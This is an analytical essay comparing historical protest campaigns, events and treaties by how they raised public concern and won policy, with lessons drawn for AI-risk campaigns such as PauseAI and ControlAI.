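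Congress passed its two most important civil rights laws, the Civil Rights Act in July 1964 and the Voting Rights Act in August 1965, while concern was high. Another civil rights bill died in the Senate in September 1966. Lower salience probably hurt it, but so did its restrictions on housing discrimination, which many northern whites opposed even though they had supported desegregation in the South.

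Later protests also made race more prominent, but they helped the movement's opponents. After riots in Newark and Detroit, the share of Americans who named crime, riots or similar problems reached about 41% in August 1967. Wasow found that when protesters used violence, newspapers wrote more about disorder, whether or not the police were also violent.

Wasow used rainfall to estimate how riots affected votes. In the week after King's assassination in April 1968, rain kept people at home in some places, making riots less likely for reasons unconnected with politics. In counties that were at least 90% white, Wasow estimated that a nearby riot cut the Democratic vote that November by 5.6 to 7.9 points. Rain in the days before the assassination, or later in the month, was not related to the vote in this way. Other methods gave a smaller effect of about 2 points, but even that may have been enough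 to elect Richard Nixon, who campaigned on law and order.

### Drunk driving after 1980

Candy Lightner founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD) in California in 1980, after a drunk driver killed her 13-year-old daughter. Over the next few years, concern about drunk driving rose while crashes fell, so a worsening problem probably doesn't explain the rise.

There is no good poll series on how many Americans ranked drunk driving among the country's main problems, so news coverage has to serve as a proxy for salience. Low (2004), in *Collective Action and News Report Framing*, counted 20 reports on drunk driving in the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* in 1979 and 1980 together, 114 in the next two years, and 197 in 1983 and 1984. Hingson, Howland and Levenson, in *Effects of Legislative Reform to Reduce Drunken Driving and Alcohol-related Traffic Fatalities*, give a much larger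 increase, fiftyfold between 1980 and 1984, but their count included magazines and more newspapers, and compared single years. Both counts show that coverage rose, but the size of the rise is uncertain.

Road deaths rose from about 44,500 in 1975 to about 51,000 in 1980, but Low found almost no change in coverage over those years. Fatal crashes then fell from 45,284 in 1980 to 39,168 in 1985, as coverage rose sharply. That is a fall of 13.5%, although Hingson and colleagues report 16%. Single-vehicle fatal crashes at night, which are the most likely to involve alcohol, fell by 20%.

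The political climate might explain the timing, though no single outside event does. *Social Construction of an Alcohol Problem* connects MADD's rise to the conservatism of the 1980s, which treated alcohol as a matter of personal morality more than of medicine or social welfare. MADD blamed the driver, which suited politicians who disliked regulating business. Ronald Reagan was elected in the year Lightner started, so the political climate fits the dates about as well as the campaign does. The two explanations are compatible, because MADD supplied reporters with stories, which a favourable climate doesn't do. Journalists told Low that they found MADD's stories very attractive. Lerner, the historian who wrote *How Americans Learned to Condemn Drunk Driving*, describes Lightner as a regular guest on national television who could debate opponents, produce memorable lines and seemingly cry at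 will.

The case for crediting MADD is strong but incomplete, because it lacks a comparison of places. MADD had more than 300 chapters by 1985, so a researcher could check whether local coverage or concern rose faster where one opened. The comparison would need care, since people were likely to start a chapter after a terrible local crash that had already alarmed the neighbours. Some of the credit also belongs to smaller groups, one of which started in New York two years before MADD.

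Attention to drunk driving peaked within about four years. Low's newspaper count fell to 132 reports in 1985 and 1986, still over six times its level before MADD. Television coverage fell faster, from 20 reports in the network news sample in 1983 and 1984 to 4 in the following two years.

Legislators acted quickly. Hingson and colleagues report 729 changes to state laws between 1981 and 1986. More than 40 states made it an offence in itself to drive with a blood alcohol level above a set limit, so prosecutors no longer had to prove that the driver was impaired. In 1984 Congress voted to withhold highway money from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol, and every state eventually complied. Low quotes a CBS report that members of MADD watched the Senate debate from the gallery.

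Some of the laws clearly worked. In states that raised the drinking age, night-time fatal crashes among the affected age groups fell by 10% to 15% compared with other states. But behaviour had started to change before the main laws passed. In Massachusetts, the share of drivers who said they had driven after five or more drinks in the past month fell from 18% in 1981 to 6% in 1985. The share who would not care at all if their best friends learned they had been arrested for drunk driving fell from 25% to 12%. Lightner's campaign may have saved lives by making drunk driving shameful as well as by changing the law.

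When attention faded, some of the progress was lost. Single-vehicle fatal crashes at night rose 7% in 1986, and Hingson and colleagues feared that the gains would disappear, as they had in Britain after its 1967 drink-driving law. Over the longer term, however, annual deaths from alcohol-impaired driving fell from around 24,000 in the early 1980s to just over 10,000 in 2010, according to *Content Analysis of Alcohol-Impaired Driving Stories in the News*. Safer cars explain part of that fall, but the new laws also stayed in force long after the evening news had stopped covering drunk driving. Four years of high attention were enough to change policy for decades.

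### The nuclear freeze, 1980–83

The campaign for a nuclear freeze is the closest of these cases to AI risk, because it warned of a catastrophe that had not happened. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American arms researcher, wrote a short appeal for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. That November, 59 of 62 towns in western Massachusetts voted for a freeze, including many that also chose Reagan for president. In June 1982 about a million people gathered in New York to support disarmament, and that autumn freeze measures won in nine of the ten states that voted on them.

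These votes show which position people took but little about how much the issue mattered to them. In 1982, when the movement was at its largest, Americans asked to name the country's most important problem chose unemployment far more often than war. The threat of war rivalled unemployment only in late 1983. By then Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner, a truck bomb had killed 241 American servicemen in Beirut, and American troops had invaded Grenada. In November a huge television audience watched *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack on Kansas. The campaign had caused none of these events, although activists organised discussions around the film.

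The danger also seemed to be growing before the movement grew. The Senate had shelved an arms treaty after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, NATO was preparing to put new missiles in Europe, and Reagan was rapidly increasing military spending. One Pentagon official told a journalist that Americans could survive a nuclear war by digging holes and covering them with doors and earth. The political scientist David Meyer argued in *A Winter of Discontent* (1990) that the government's policies and language gave the movement its opportunity. That seems right, because peace groups had made similar demands through the 1970s and attracted little notice.

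The campaign therefore deserves only modest credit for raising fear of nuclear war. It achieved more by giving frightened people a specific demand. Voters could have an opinion on whether both sides should stop without understanding missile ranges.

Congress never adopted the freeze. The House of Representatives rejected it by two votes in August 1982 and passed a weakened, non-binding version in May 1983. The Senate voted it down in October, as concern about war was peaking. A year later Reagan won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who had endorsed the freeze, and the movement shrank quickly.

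The freeze campaign's influence on Reagan is harder to judge. In April 1982 he began saying that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought, and arms talks with the Soviet Union opened that June. The historian Lawrence Wittner gives the peace movement much of the credit for this change and for the treaties that followed. Others point out that the first of those treaties came in 1987, five years after the campaign peaked and two years after Mikhail Gorbachev took power. The movement probably made Reagan more eager to talk, but an agreement required a willing Soviet leader.

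### The immigrant marches of 2006

In December 2005, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have made it a crime to be in the United States without permission. Between March and May 2006, several million people marched against it, most of them Latino.

A large national survey of Latinos happened to be under way when the marches began. In *The Influence of Social Protests on Issue Salience among Latinos*, Carey, Branton and Martinez-Ebers (2014) compared people interviewed before the marches began with people interviewed afterward. The later group was more likely to name undocumented immigration as the most important problem facing Latinos. The same researchers recalled in *Social Protest and Policy Attitudes* that people who lived near a march were also more likely to name it.

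This is the only one of the five cases in which researchers compared the priorities of people who were more and less exposed to a campaign. The marches probably did raise the issue's salience among Latinos, but their effect is hard to separate from that of the bill. Congress was debating immigration throughout the spring, so concern might have risen without any marches. Comparing people by how near they lived to a march gives better evidence, but organisers marched in cities with many immigrants, where the bill was most frightening. The question was about problems facing Latinos, so the result doesn't show whether other Americans gave immigration more weight.

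The survey ended that summer, too soon to show how long the effect lasted. In a separate survey, 63% of Latinos told Pew Research Center that the marches were the start of a lasting movement, but the marches a year later were much smaller. In later polls of Latino voters, the share who called immigration an important issue rose from 42% in 2008 to 57% in 2012, then fell to 21% in 2016. Arizona had passed a harsh immigration law before the 2012 poll, so the rise can't be credited to marches six years earlier.

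The bill never became law, and *The Influence of Mass Protests on Political Attitudes* (2015) concludes that the marches helped to stop it but produced no lasting policy. The main immigration law that Congress passed in 2006 was the Secure Fence Act, which authorised about 700 miles of fencing along the Mexican border. The marchers needed only enough senators to block the bill, whereas legal status for undocumented immigrants would have required a majority in both chambers. AI risk campaigns face the harder task because they need governments to pass new laws.

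### British climate protest, 2018–19

YouGov regularly asks British people to choose the three most important issues facing the country from a list. It reported that the share choosing the environment rarely passed 10% before 2018. The share then rose in two stages, and the case for crediting campaigners is much stronger for the second.

Concern rose gradually at first. *Polls reveal surge in concern in UK about climate change* (Barasi, 2019) reports that the environment averaged 9% in the last three polls of 2017 and 17% in the three polls before mid-April 2019. Much of this rise has explanations other than campaigning. In October 2018 the UN's climate panel published a heavily covered report on what it would take to limit warming to 1.5°C. Extinction Rebellion, the group behind the largest British protests, launched three weeks later, and British pupils began striking from school in large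 numbers only in February 2019.

The second stage took about two weeks. From 15 April, Extinction Rebellion blocked roads and bridges in central London, and police made more than 1,000 arrests. In a poll on 29 and 30 April, 24% chose the environment, and by June the figure in YouGov's polling was 27%. Neither the climate itself nor the UN report, which was six months old, is likely to explain such a quick rise. During the protests, the BBC also broadcast a documentary about climate change presented by David Attenborough, and Greta Thunberg, the Swedish teenager who had started the school strikes, visited Parliament. Thunberg was a campaigner herself, so of these two events only the documentary offers an explanation other than campaigning.

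Jumps of this size are rare. Barasi had earlier studied how UN conferences, climate panel reports, extreme weather and protests affected British concern between 2006 and 2014, and found only one change as fast, after the floods of early 2014. This gives reason to doubt that the panel's 2018 report caused the jump in April 2019, and equal reason to be careful about crediting protest, since earlier protests hadn't moved opinion either. Extinction Rebellion's protests may have had a different effect because they were much more disruptive.

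Some evidence on the local effects of campaigning concerns politicians rather than the public. The 553 British MPs who used Twitter together posted about climate 5.9 times a day in 2017 and 2018, and 33.9 times a day in 2019. MPs posted more on the day of a school strike in their own constituency and the day after, by about 0.1 posts per strike on average. But they were no more likely to raise climate in the House of Commons, even in two debates triggered by public petitions on the environment. Tweeting is quick and reaches the people an MP wants to please, whereas speaking time in the Commons is scarce. The local strikes seem to have prompted MPs to make a gesture to constituents, but there is little sign that MPs gave climate greater priority.

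The effect on voters may have been larger elsewhere in Europe. Hussain, Shamsi and Sinha (2024) found that climate protests increased news coverage and Google searches on the subject, and that school strikes raised support for Green parties in the May 2019 European elections.

The protests and the documentary together probably caused most of the April jump. The protests contributed more, because they lasted eleven days and filled the news. They contributed much less to the rise from 9% to 17%.

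The lasting concern after the jump is more impressive than the jump itself. After the 2014 floods, concern about the environment reached 23%, then halved within two weeks. After April 2019 it kept rising slowly until the pandemic, when it fell to the low 20s. It then recovered to a record 40% in November 2021, during the UN climate summit in Glasgow. Continued campaigning may have made the difference, as there were more school strikes that September and another round of protests in October. But heatwaves and the summit also kept climate in the news, and no one has separated these causes.

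On 1 May 2019 the House of Commons declared a climate emergency, which was one of Extinction Rebellion's demands. The declaration had no legal force, but in June Parliament passed a law requiring Britain to cut its net greenhouse gas emissions to zero by 2050. Campaigners had asked for 2025. Work on the law began before the protests. Ministers had asked their official advisers for a new target in October 2018, a week after the UN panel's report and two weeks before Extinction Rebellion launched. The advice arrived on 2 May, when climate had suddenly become one of the public's main concerns, and the government accepted it within weeks. Salience probably sped up the decision and made it harder to oppose, but the target came from officials who had already prepared it, much as Kingdon's account of policy windows would predict. Extinction Rebellion's tactics also led Parliament to pass a later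 law that campaigners didn't want, which gave the police more powers against disruptive protests.

### What the campaigns had in common, and what AI risk campaigns have

These five campaigns are famous, and many forgotten ones had similar features, so anything the five share may also be common among failures. The differences between the five are more useful to compare.

| Campaign | Victims | Main demand | Organisations it could use | Conflict people could see |
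|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil rights | Black southerners, including children attacked by police | End segregation and protect the right to vote | Black churches, colleges and established civil rights groups | Police violence against peaceful marchers |
| Drunk driving | People killed by drunk drivers, and their parents | Tougher laws | Few at first, then hundreds of new local chapters | Bereaved parents against lenient courts |
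| Nuclear freeze | None yet | Both sides stop building weapons | Churches, peace groups and town meetings | Very large, mostly peaceful rallies |
| 2006 marches | Immigrants and their families | Drop the House bill | Churches, unions and Spanish-language radio | Very large marches against a particular bill |
| British climate protest | Mostly future generations | Declare an emergency and end net emissions by 2025 | Mostly new groups and school networks | Blocked roads and mass arrests |

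AI risk campaigns' demands, "pause" and "ban superintelligence", are as easy to understand as the nuclear "freeze". But a simple demand can still achieve little by itself. The freeze won support almost everywhere it was on the ballot and still got nothing binding from Congress.

The campaigns most obviously lack identifiable victims. Nobody has died because people lost control of a superintelligent system. The people who most resemble Lightner are parents whose children killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots, some of whom have testified to Congress. They are persuasive witnesses, but for a different demand. A law against drunk driving addresses deaths caused by drunk drivers, but a ban on superintelligence wouldn't address deaths linked to chatbots already on sale. Victims are not essential, since British climate protests raised salience with few identifiable victims at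 home, but those protests followed decades of environmental education, and protesters could point to floods and fires.

AI campaigns also have few existing organisations to draw on. King could call on churches that met every week, knew their members and could raise bail money. PauseAI and ControlAI both began in 2023 and have had to recruit supporters mostly one at a time. MADD built a network within five years of its founding, but its members had a personal reason to join. The quickest source of organised support for AI campaigns is probably the local groups fighting data centres, which won nearly all their ballot measures in November 2026. But those groups have their own priorities, and many would be satisfied if the data centre went to another county.

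AI campaigners have tried to stage conflict. In 2025 members of the protest group Stop AI blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices, and activists held hunger strikes outside Anthropic in San Francisco and Google DeepMind in London. The protests got some coverage, but far less than Birmingham or the London blockades, partly because they were small and partly because the companies have mostly ignored the protesters. Wasow's account of the 1960s suggests that peaceful protest gets less attention when the authorities show restraint. It is also hard to portray a company as a villain when its chief executive says that AI is dangerous and has called for a slowdown.

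Most people already agree with the campaigns' general aim, an advantage the civil rights movement lacked at first. Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) cites research by Jon Agnone which found that protest and favourable public opinion together influenced American environmental laws in ways that neither could alone. The Fund pays for disruptive climate protest, so it has an interest in that conclusion, and both protest and opinion may have been responding to the same environmental problems. But if Agnone is right, protest is most effective where the public already supports a policy and politicians doubt that anyone cares enough to insist on it. Independent safety standards for AI fit that description better than a ban on superintelligence, on which the public is more divided.

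## Issues raised by events or leaders, and policies won at low salience

The largest one-month rise in Gallup's monthly polling followed the attacks of 11 September 2001, not a campaign. In a poll that ended the day before, fewer than one American in 200 named terrorism as the country's most important problem. A month later 46% did, according to Gallup's *Nine Years After 9/11, Few See Terrorism as Top U.S. Problem* (2010). Civil rights rose almost as far in 1963, but over about six months and after years of organising.

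Events and political leaders have raised the salience of several other issues more than most campaigns do. Governments have also adopted some important policies that hardly any voters ranked as a priority. Both kinds of case suggest ways for AI risk campaigns to get action without slowly winning the public's attention.

### Attacks and accidents

The share of Americans who named terrorism fell quickly at first and then slowly. It had dropped to 37% by November 2001, 19% by September 2002, 11% by September 2006 and 1% by August 2010. GZERO Media's *Terrorism fades as Americans' top concern* (2026) puts it below 1% in August 2026.

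Fear of terrorism lasted much longer than its place at the top of the public's list of priorities. The Cato Institute's *Public Opinion and Counterterrorism Policy* finds no notable change in Americans' fears about terrorism in the 15 years after 2001. In 2010, 75% told Gallup that terrorism would be extremely or very important to their vote. After the financial crisis, most people still worried about terrorism but were more likely to think of the economy first.

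While concern was high, Congress passed the Patriot Act, which widened the government's surveillance powers, within seven weeks of the September 11 attacks. Officials could move that fast partly because they had proposed some of the same powers years earlier.

Accidents tend to produce smaller and shorter rises. In April 2010 an oil rig working for BP exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people and starting a huge leak. The share of Americans who named disaster response as the country's main problem rose from 1% in early May to 18% in mid-June, according to Gallup's *In U.S., Economy, Oil Spill Rank as Most Important Problems* (2010). By early July it had fallen to 7%, according to Gallup's *Economy Dominates as Nation's Most Important Problem* (2010), although BP did not stop the leak until 15 July. Gallup suggests that the share fell because the spill was no longer new, or because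 people were growing more confident that BP would fix it.

The oil spill's score fell by about three fifths in a month, while terrorism's took most of a year to fall that much. After 2001, wars, airport searches and new threats kept reminding people of terrorism. The spill also took more than two weeks to register, so a poll taken soon after an AI incident could miss a later rise.

The accident most like a failure of advanced AI is probably the one at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979. The public did not understand the reactor, which partly melted down with no apparent harm to anyone's health. Resources for the Future's *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island* reviews more than forty polls from the following months. Before the accident, Americans who favoured building more nuclear plants outnumbered opponents by 26 percentage points. Their lead fell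 to 1 point shortly afterwards, recovered to 19 points by August, disappeared for a while when a presidential commission published its report in the autumn, and stood at 12 points in January 1980.

These polls asked what people thought of nuclear power, so they don't show whether it became a higher priority for anyone. Support varied widely with the policy. Between 67% and 75% approved of a temporary halt to new plants until experts had answered the safety questions, but only 15% to 20% wanted to close every plant for good. Americans now make a similar distinction between slowing AI and stopping it.

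*Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that news coverage mattered more than the physical damage. Earlier American nuclear accidents had drawn far less attention, although some killed people. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a company covering up a near-meltdown, had opened less than two weeks before Three Mile Island, and the accident took up 40% of evening television news in its first week. The essay covers only one case and calls its evidence weak. Its most useful observation is that the government reorganised its nuclear regulator after the accident, but the reforms did little to make a meltdown less likely, and the industry's own safety programme seems to have worked better. An AI accident could likewise produce a quick response from a regulator that lacks the knowledge to make it effective.

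### Drugs, the deficit and Europe

American concern about drugs rose sharply in the late 1980s while drug use was falling. In April 1986, 2% of people in a New York Times and CBS News poll named drugs as the country's main problem, and in September 1989, 64% did (Goode and Ben-Yehuda, *The American Drug Panic of the 1980s*, 1994). But a federal survey found that the number of people who had used an illegal drug in the past month fell by 37% between 1985 and 1988 (Los Angeles Times, *Illegal Drug Use Drops but Crack Addiction Soars*, 1989). Ten years earlier, when drug use was at a record high, drugs were not among the problems people most often mentioned to Gallup.

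Beckett (1994), in *Setting the Public Agenda*, compared public concern about crime and drugs with official statistics, news coverage and government activity. Concern was associated with government activity and, to some extent, news coverage, but not with the reported amount of crime or drug use. Hill, Oliver and Marion (2012), in *Presidential Politics and the Problem of Drugs in America*, found that between 1969 and 2004 presidents influenced public opinion on drugs through the media and did not seem to influence it directly.

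The 1989 polls fit that account. On 5 September President George H. W. Bush called drugs "the gravest domestic threat facing our nation today" in his televised *Address to the Nation on the National Drug Control Strategy*. Within a week 63% of people named drugs as the nation's biggest problem in a Gallup poll, up 36 points in about three months. But only 39% had seen any of the speech, according to Pew Research Center (1989), and much of the rise came before it. The Los Angeles Times' *4 of 10 in Poll Rate Drugs Worst Problem* reports that concern in another poll had already risen from 19% in January to 44% in August. By then the administration had spent months preparing its drug strategy, and major newspapers, news magazines and wire services had quadrupled their coverage of drugs since June, according to the Los Angeles Times' *63% Call Drugs Nation's Biggest Problem*.

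The public's worry had some basis. Crack, a cheap and highly addictive form of cocaine, had spread through several cities since 1985. The survey that found fewer drug users overall also found a third more people using cocaine every week, and it left out prisoners and homeless people. People living near crack markets had good reason to think that things were getting worse.

The fall in concern is harder to explain by changes in the drug problem itself. The share naming drugs dropped from 64% in September 1989 to 38% in November and 10% the following August, while the crack epidemic continued. Goode and Ben-Yehuda attribute the drop partly to the recession and the crisis in the Persian Gulf. But the figure had already fallen to 18% by July 1990, the month before Iraq invaded Kuwait. Politicians and journalists had more probably turned to other issues. After eleven months, the share naming drugs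 was less than a sixth of its peak, whereas the share naming terrorism was still about two fifths of its peak.

The drug laws lasted longer than the public concern behind them. In September 1986, when about one person in eight named drugs as the main problem, the House of Representatives passed a large anti-drug bill by 393 votes to 16. The final law set the same minimum sentence for five grams of crack as for 500 grams of powder cocaine. Many legislators came to regret this, but Congress did not narrow the difference until 2010. A sudden surge in public concern, which some AI campaigners hope for, carries a similar risk, because legislators in a hurry can write bad laws that are hard to repeal.

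In 1992 Ross Perot, a Texan billionaire, drew public attention to the federal budget deficit, as presidents had done with drugs. He ran for president as an independent, bought long television slots to explain the deficit with charts, and called it the "crazy old aunt in the attic" whom nobody would discuss (McGee, 2020, *How Billionaire Ross Perot Brought Populism Back to Presidential Politics*). Pew Research Center (1992) credits him with reviving a dormant concern. That October, 40% of registered voters chose cutting the deficit as the next president's highest priority, and 31% chose unemployment.

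The 40% came from a list of eight problems, which inflates the figure for any issue on it. In the exit poll published in KFF's *Health Care Reform and the 1992 Presidential Election* (2005), 21% of voters named the deficit as one of the one or two issues that mattered most in their vote, half as many as named the economy and jobs. That was still enough to change policy, because Perot won 19% of the vote and both parties wanted his voters. The Los Angeles Times' *Deficit Reduction Has Forced Change on Clinton* (1993) judged that the budget then before Congress owed nearly as much to Perot as to President Clinton.

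Concern about the deficit has since depended more on political fights over the budget than on the size of the deficit. Concern rose from 8% in October 1995 to 19% in January 1996, according to The Spokesman-Review, after a dispute between Clinton and Congress had twice shut down the government. It stayed at about 2% under George W. Bush, then reached 17% in April 2011 during another budget dispute, according to Gallup's *Budget Rises as Most Important Problem to Highest Since '96* (2011). In September 2026 it was 2% again, although the government was borrowing a larger share of national income than in 1992.

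Perot was a campaigner, so his case is only partial evidence against the view that campaigns make issues salient. He spent more than $60 million of his own money, and volunteers in all fifty states collected the signatures that put him on the ballot. But he also had influence that advertising can't provide, because he took part in the presidential debates and could draw enough votes from either party to make it lose the election.

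In Britain, party leaders turned membership of the European Union into a major issue after years in which few voters had thought much about it. Europe had been more prominent in 1997, when 43% of people in one poll named it among the main issues, but the figure later fell to 6%, according to Full Fact's *Europe not the biggest issue, say polls*. The Fabian Society found that only 2% of voters ranked the EU as the most important issue in 2014. Even among supporters of UKIP, a party founded to take Britain out of the EU, only 7% did.

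Prime Minister David Cameron promised a referendum on EU membership in January 2013, after 81 of his own MPs had defied him to vote for one and UKIP had begun to attract Conservative voters. Public concern came later. In February 2016, once Cameron had renegotiated Britain's terms and announced the date, 20% of those polled named the EU among the main issues, including 10% who called it the most important. By April, two months before Britain voted to leave, the total was 30%, the highest since 1999, according to Ipsos (2016).

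Persistent campaigners won that referendum by threatening one party's unity and votes, without first having to make Europe a national priority. Their success supports PauseAI's British strategy of organising a few hundred constituents in the right places more than it supports trying to move AI up Gallup's list.

### American concern about climate change

Climate change is the best example of a long campaign with little lasting rise in public priority. Gallup's environment category, which covers pollution as well as climate, was at 1% in every month from April to September 2026. Yet in March, 44% of Americans told Gallup that they worried a great deal about climate change, according to UPI (2026). About as many, 46%, worried a great deal about the environmental effects of AI data centres, a much newer issue.

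The share of people who worried a great deal about the climate rose from 26% in 2004 to 41% in 2007, then fell to 28% in 2010, as The Journalist's Resource reports. *Shifting public opinion on climate change* (Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins, 2012) examines such changes between 2002 and 2010 and finds that the largest influences on concern were the state of the economy and elite cues, the signals politicians send about what their supporters should think. News coverage also mattered, but it mostly followed the politicians and the economy. Extreme weather had no effect on national opinion, and publicising scientific findings had very little.

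Informing people about climate science achieved little, which is discouraging for ControlAI's plan to inform people about extinction. The findings are less discouraging for campaigning in general, because Brulle and colleagues describe political mobilisation by both elites and advocacy groups as critical. Campaigners may also have influenced what the politicians said, so they may be responsible for part of the effect of elite cues. Brulle and Jenkins advise campaigners to connect communication to a broader political strategy, since education alone is unlikely to sustain support.

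Congress passed the largest climate spending in American history while climate was a low public priority. The Inflation Reduction Act of August 2022 set aside about $370 billion for clean energy and climate over ten years. That month, 37% of Americans told Gallup that the country's most important problem was an economic one, and Democrats named the law after inflation. They had promised climate action to their own activists, narrowly controlled both chambers, and needed no Republican votes for a budget bill.

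The law did not last well. Climate had become a partisan issue, and Republicans reversed many Biden-era policies after regaining power, as Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) describes. Low salience may have made the repeal easier, since few voters were likely to punish it, but the change of government is enough to explain the repeal.

### Three treaties won without mass priority

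PauseAI argues that a treaty could ban superhuman AI because treaties have already banned blinding laser weapons and CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. These precedents fit poorly with its claim that a treaty requires public awareness and support, because neither issue was ever among the main problems that Americans named to Gallup.

The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that CFCs, then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Many Americans stopped buying aerosol sprays, and the United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. But by the mid-1980s ozone was mainly a subject for scientists, diplomats and industry. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve production of the main CFCs by the end of the century, and they later agreed to end it.

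The scientific case against CFCs was strong but incomplete when negotiators met in Montreal. British researchers had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, but scientists had not yet proved that CFCs caused it. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, emphasises in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that governments acted on a risk they could not yet be sure of. Experts did agree that CFCs were the suspected cause and that the remedy was to produce less of them.

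Economics made the decision much easier. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If the United States had made the same cuts alone, its benefits would still have been almost $1.4 trillion, or about 65 times the cost. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses these estimates to explain why the United States led on ozone and held back on climate.

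The companies also had little to lose. DuPont, the largest producer, earned only about 2% of its revenue from CFCs. It had opposed regulation for years, but it expected it could develop substitutes once rules created a market for them, and it could hope to sell them. The treaty restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and rich countries later set up a fund to help poorer ones switch to substitutes.

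The ban on blinding lasers had even less to do with public opinion. Sweden and the International Committee of the Red Cross pressed for it from the late 1980s, and Human Rights Watch publicised American laser programmes in 1995. That autumn the Pentagon dropped its opposition, and governments adopted the ban in October. It covers only lasers designed to blind people permanently. Armies gave up a weapon that they had hardly begun to use and could replace by other means, and they kept their lasers for measuring distances, guiding bombs and temporarily dazzling an enemy.

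The landmine treaty owed much more to campaigning. Six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992, and it grew to include more than a thousand groups. The campaign could point to identifiable victims, thousands of whom were losing limbs every year, and in January 1997 Princess Diana was photographed walking through an Angolan minefield. But it directed much of its effort at friendly governments. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited every willing country to return to Ottawa within fourteen months to sign a ban, and 122 did. Many people sympathised with the victims, but there is little sign that they ranked landmines among their own country's main problems.

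Axworthy succeeded so quickly because he did not wait for the great powers, and the United States, Russia and China never joined the treaty. It still saved many lives, because the countries that joined cleared the mines from their own land and destroyed their stocks. The treaty was weaker where governments feared an enemy that had not joined. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all decided to leave.

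### How frontier AI compares

Experts on the most advanced AI systems agree on less than the ozone scientists did. According to a figure PauseAI cites, 86% of AI researchers consider the control problem real and important, but even those researchers disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, when it might come and whether a halt would help. Scientists could also measure ozone from year to year to see whether the treaty was working, whereas nobody can measure how close an AI system is to escaping human control.

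Specialised AI systems can substitute for superintelligence in some uses, such as designing proteins or reading scans, without being able to run a company or a war. A government could therefore ban superintelligence and keep many of the benefits. But specialised systems would not satisfy companies and armed forces that want a general system so they can outperform their rivals at everything. This makes them a less complete substitute than the new coolants that replaced CFCs, which did the same job.

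A ban on building more capable models would hurt large and powerful companies. Building those models is most of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, and Nvidia depends on selling the chips to train them, whereas DuPont could stop making CFCs and continue its other business. The AI industry is less hostile than this comparison suggests, since leaders of several AI companies have called for a slowdown, but a slowdown that binds all rivals equally would harm them much less than a ban.

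The biggest difference lies in what a country gains by acting alone. A government benefits from stopping alone only if

harm avoided by stopping alone > cost of stopping alone.

For the United States, the benefit of cutting CFCs alone was about 65 times the cost. The benefit to a country of forgoing superintelligence alone could be close to zero even if the danger is enormous, because a system that a rival builds a year later could do the same harm. The Ottawa approach to banning landmines has the same weakness when applied to superintelligence. A country that clears its own minefields protects its own people, but a hundred countries without advanced AI companies could sign a ban on superintelligence and be hardly any safer.

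AI compares most favorably with CFCs on enforcement. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, so production was easy to count, and even fewer make the most advanced chips. If the United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan and their allies agreed, they could refuse to sell chips and chipmaking machines to countries outside a treaty, much as the Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs. That would give other governments a reason to join, but the first group would have to want the treaty already.

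More modest AI policies are closer to the ozone case. Independent safety tests and mandatory incident reports cost companies little compared with a ban, and a country that requires them protects its residents from systems sold there, whatever its rivals do. A government could reasonably adopt them without waiting for voters to rank AI any higher. A ban on superintelligence would hurt powerful interests and offers much less to a country that acts alone, so its supporters would need another source of pressure. Getting much of the public to treat the issue as a priority is one of the few available.

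## Which party owns the issue, and what politicians do with it once it rises

When voters start to care more about an issue, the party they trust on it usually gains. Political scientists say that party owns the issue, meaning voters think it handles the issue best or cares about it most. In the United States, Republicans have long owned taxes and Democrats have long owned health care. Neither party clearly owns AI, so campaigners who make voters care more about it can't be sure which politicians will take it up or what those politicians will ask for.

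### How owning an issue wins votes

Ian Budge and Dennis Farlie introduced the idea in 1983. They thought that parties mostly talk about different issues, rather than taking opposite sides on the same questions, as many accounts of elections had it. A party with a good reputation on crime talks about crime, while a rival with a good reputation on schools talks about schools. Petrocik (1996), in *Issue Ownership in Presidential Elections, with a 1980 Case-Study*, applied the theory to American presidential campaigns. On this account, a campaign changes how many people are thinking about crime when they vote, but rarely changes their minds about which party is better on it.

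Suppose voters trust Democrats more on health care by 20 points and Republicans more on crime by 20 points, and each votes for the party they trust more on the issue they care about most. If half care most about health care and half about crime, the election is a tie. If the health care group grows to 60%, the Democrats win by 4 points (0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 20), even though nobody has changed their opinion of either party.

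Petrocik also allowed for short-term advantages. When prices rise sharply or a war goes badly, voters blame the president's party, and the opposition gets what he called a lease on the issue. A lease can end when conditions improve or the opposition takes office, whereas ownership often lasts for decades.

The theory fits American presidential elections fairly well. In 11 of the 14 elections between 1952 and 2004, the winner was the candidate whose television advertisements put more emphasis on his own party's issues. If emphasis made no difference, a record at least that good would occur only about 3% of the time. But a candidate finds it easier to talk about his party's issues in a year when voters already care about them, so the advertisements may not have caused the wins.

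Research on other elections is less consistent. Walgrave, Tresch and Lefevere (2015), in *The Conceptualisation and Measurement of Issue Ownership*, found that some studies show a direct effect of ownership on votes, while others show one only when the voter cares about the issue. Many studies also find parties talking about their opponents' issues. Minozzi (2012) suggests that whether candidates for Congress campaign on issues they don't own depends on how salient the issue is and how close the race is. German parties' press releases from 2000 to 2010 tended to follow their own voters' priorities. If AI keeps rising in salience, politicians in both parties will probably talk about it, regardless of which party owns the issue.

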